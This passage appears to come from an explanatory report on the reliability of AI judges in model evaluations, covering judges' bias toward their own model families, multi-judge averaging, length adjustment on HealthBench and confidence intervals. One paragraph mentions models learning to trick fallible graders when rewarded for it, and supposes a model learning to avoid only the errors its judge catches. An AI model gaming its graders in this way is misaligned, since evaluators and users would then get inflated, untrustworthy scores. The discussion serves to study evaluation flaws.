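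If GPT-5.4 gave OpenAI's models 2.5 points more than it gave equally good Claude answers, Astra's lead over Fable 5 would be an artefact of the judging. There is no direct evidence that it did, and Fable 5 finished slightly ahead of Sol under the same judge. OpenAI has since revised Astra's score to 64.7 in the system card, which would widen the lead to 3.8 points if Fable 5's score stands. Scoring the same answers with another developer's model would be a cheap way to check whether the lead depends on the judge.

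Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding leaderboard addresses judges' bias toward their own model families by averaging the scores of three judges, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose each judge adds 3 points to the score of any model from its own family. If the leaderboard used only OpenAI's judge, OpenAI's models would score 3 points too high relative to everyone else's. Averaging the three judges adds 1 point to the score of every model from these developers, so comparisons among those models are fair.

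Developers without a judge on the panel, such as Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek, get no bonus, so their models would score 1 point too low relative to those from the three developers on the panel. If the judges differed in how much they favor their own developer's models, some of those three would also have an advantage over the others. With bonuses of 6, 3 and 0 points, they would gain 2, 1 and 0 points.

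### When a judge's bias cancels

The best defence of a single judge is that most readers care about comparisons, and a judge that scores every model 3 points too high still gets the differences right. OpenAI relies on a version of this argument. In the GPT-5.6 card, it compares one simulation with another to remove distortions caused by the procedure. In all three cards, it lists older models' scores beside the new model's. It warns in the two 2026 cards that graders and datasets change, so safety scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the latest ones.

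The argument can be written out with the symbols used earlier to correct for lenient judges, where g is a model's true accuracy, t is the share of true claims that the judge accepts and n is the share of false ones that it rejects. If t and n are the same for the old model (g₁) and the new one (g₂), then

measured gain = (g₂ − g₁) × (t + n − 1)

If a judge is imperfect but better than chance, the measured gain has the right sign but is too small, as in the earlier example about rankings. So the bias doesn't quite cancel even under ideal conditions, but a large improvement like the one from o3 to GPT-5 would be hard to attribute to it.

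The defence fails when t or n differs between the models. Suppose that 10 percent of each model's claims are false. The judge never rejects a true claim and catches 80 percent of the old model's false ones. The new model's mistakes are subtler, such as a wrong year in an otherwise correct biography, and the judge catches only 40 percent of them. The developer would report that the error rate fell from 8 percent to 4, although it stayed at 10.

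There are good reasons to expect such differences. In the trial of the university chatbot, the judge's scores were closer to people's when the chatbot gave better answers, and a judge like that understates improvement. Training could instead lead a judge to overstate it. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-5 card that models may learn to trick fallible graders when rewarded for it. A model trained against a judge similar to the one that later scores it may have learned to avoid only the errors that the judge catches.

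Length is another cause, and the GPT-5.6 card contains a reversal involving it. Longer answers have more chances to meet HealthBench's criteria, so OpenAI adjusts scores for length. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 2,313 characters and Sol's averaged 1,764.

| HealthBench score | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the adjustment | 58.4 | 55.6 | Sol is worse by 2.8 points |
| With the adjustment | 56.5 | 57.0 | Sol is slightly better |

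This bias comes more from the scoring criteria than from the judge, but it has the same effect as a judge's length bias. It would cancel out if the two models' answers were the same length. OpenAI could correct it because length is easy to measure. Nobody has an equally simple measure of how subtle a model's mistakes are, or how much its style appeals to a particular judge.

### Two judges, opposite conclusions

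Suppose that a developer scores an old and a new model with two judges.

| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 91% | 92% | +1 point |
| Judge B | 91.5% | 90% | −1.5 points |

The new model scores higher than the old one with judge A but lower with judge B, so a developer using only one judge would either announce a gain or look for the cause of a decline. On the old model, the judges' scores are half a point apart, so the judges look interchangeable.

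If each judge's bias were constant, the gap between their scores would be the same for both models, because subtracting one judge's score from the other's cancels out the model's true accuracy. Here A scores the old model half a point lower than B does and the new model 2 points higher, a swing of 2.5 points. Unless this swing is due to chance, at least one judge's bias changed between the models. Whatever the true change in accuracy, at least one judge's estimate of it is off by at least 1.25 points, which is more than the gain A reports.

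The gap between judges therefore tests the cancelling argument without human labels, though the test can only count against the argument. If the gap stays the same, both biases may be constant, or both may have shifted together because the new model has learned to write in a style that both judges score more highly. With one judge, there is no gap, so the assumption goes untested.

In the privacy benchmark described earlier, the gap between the two judges was nearly the same for the Llama and Qwen models. In the research misconduct test, it was almost a point wider for OpenAI's models than for Anthropic's. Differences of that size could erase the half-point and one-point gains that often separate leading models, but not a gain of 10 points.

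### What confidence intervals leave out

Error bars on a release score usually account only for the choice of questions and treat the judge's verdicts as correct. The GPT-5.6 card uses Fisher's exact test, which compares the number of flagged replies from two models and calculates how likely a difference that large would be by chance. The test also treats the flags as correct. If the judge flags one model's sound replies more often than the other's, the test may well find a significant difference, and a larger sample makes that more likely.

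The same thing happens with the two judges above. If each model's score is based on 1,000 independent claims, the 95 percent margin of error for the change is about 2.4 points. Neither judge A's 1-point gain nor judge B's 1.5-point loss is significant, and a careful developer would announce neither. With 100,000 claims, the margin shrinks to about a quarter of a point, so both changes are highly significant even though they contradict each other.

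A developer could widen the interval by also treating the judges as a sample of all the judges it might reasonably have used. The average change across A and B is a loss of 0.25 points. With only two judges to estimate how much judges vary, the standard 95 percent interval runs from a loss of about 16 points to a gain of about 16, which is too wide to be useful. Two judges are enough to show that the conclusion depends on the judge, but to measure by how much, the developer needs more judges or human labels for claims from both models.
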